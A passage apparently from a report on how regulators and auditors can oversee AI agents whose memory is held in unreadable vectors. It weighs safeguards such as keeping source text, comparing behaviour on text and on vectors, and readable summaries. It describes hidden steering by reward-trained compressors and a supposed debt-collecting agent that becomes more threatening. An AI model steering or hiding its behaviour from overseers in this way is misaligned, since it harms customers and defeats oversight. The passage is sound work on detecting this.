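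The EU has made such reporting more formal. Companies that sign its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to send its AI Office a safety report on each of their most capable models. Constantin (2026) writes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the code turns the position paper's request into a filing to that office. By this account, a signatory has to tell the regulator how well overseers can monitor the model's reasoning, whether or not it tells the public.

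The request was about reasoning, so the duty may well not cover stored memory. A company could accurately report that its model writes clear, honest reasoning, yet leave out that the agent built on that model takes its instructions from vectors, which people can't read. Regulators could close this gap by also asking which of a system's lasting records exist only as vectors and whether the source text still exists.

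### Safeguards and what they cost

Developers can keep the source text, compare the decoder's behaviour with text and with vectors, or require a readable copy of the memory. Which of these helps depends on the case:

| Safeguard | Fixed prompt | Rewritten memory | Compressor trained on rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the source text | Shows the company's instructions | Shows what went in, but not what survived | Doesn't show what the compressor added |
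| Compare text with vectors | Can find dropped rules | Works only while the history fits in the decoder's context | Finds differences, some of which are intended |
| Require a readable copy | Unnecessary, since the prompt exists | Useful if engineers rebuild the memory from it | May leave out what the compressor added |

Keeping the text takes by far the least storage, because the contract's token numbers add less than half a per cent to the space its 50 vectors take up. The bigger problems are that an archive of customers' messages is a target for thieves and may conflict with promises to delete data. A company could limit these risks by encrypting the archive and giving the key to an independent auditor.

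For a rewritten memory, the company should also keep each version of the compressor. An auditor could then repeat every update from the saved messages and compare the result with the stored vectors, which would show whether anyone had edited the memory directly. Repeating the updates takes as much computation as the original updates did.

Comparing behaviour takes more compute because the decoder has to process the full text. A short question about the full contract takes up 1,020 input positions instead of 70, so repeating one request in a hundred with the full text would add about 15% to the positions the decoder processes. Engineers could measure the difference between the two sets of predictions with the same KL divergence they use for distillation.

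Random checks of this kind are good at finding common problems but often miss rare ones. If the vectors changed the decoder's behaviour in one request out of 10,000, checking 1% of requests would turn up an affected one about once in every million requests. Auditors can do better by writing requests about the subjects that worry them most, such as refunds, secrets or dangerous instructions.

Deciding which differences matter is a harder problem. All lossy compression changes some answers, and a compressor trained on rewards is supposed to make the decoder behave differently than it would with the full text. The auditor of the debt-collecting agent would have to separate the changes that made it more competent from those that made it more threatening. The auditor can't do that with a single number, so someone would have to read the differing answers.

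A readable copy could be a written summary that the agent updates along with its vectors. Producing a thousand tokens a night takes little compute, but nothing guarantees that the summary matches the vectors, and the agent could act on something the summary leaves out. Engineers could make the memory depend on the summary by regularly deleting the vectors and compressing the summary into new ones. After each rebuild, everything the memory held from the source messages would have passed through words that an overseer could read, much as long reasoning has to in an ordinary model. The memory would lose whatever the summary failed to capture, which was a lot in LatentPress's comparison. Rebuilding also wouldn't remove steering that the compressor adds every time it runs.

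As a compromise for latent reasoning, Ferreira and colleagues suggest reserving some of the vectors and training them directly for monitoring. A compressor could do the same by adding five vectors to the contract's 50 and training them so that a standard reader can list the main obligations. The compression ratio would fall only from 20 to about 18. However, the decoder might rely on the other 50 vectors for information missing from the five, so an auditor would still need to compare behaviour.

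Hidden steering may be easier to discourage during training than to find afterwards. Jiang and colleagues penalise written summaries that make an agent's predictions differ from those it would make from the original history. The same penalty would work on vectors and would limit how far a reward could pull the debt-collecting agent away from what the customer's file supports. It would also prevent some of the improvements the reward was meant to produce, and would protect only against changes that show up in the training examples.
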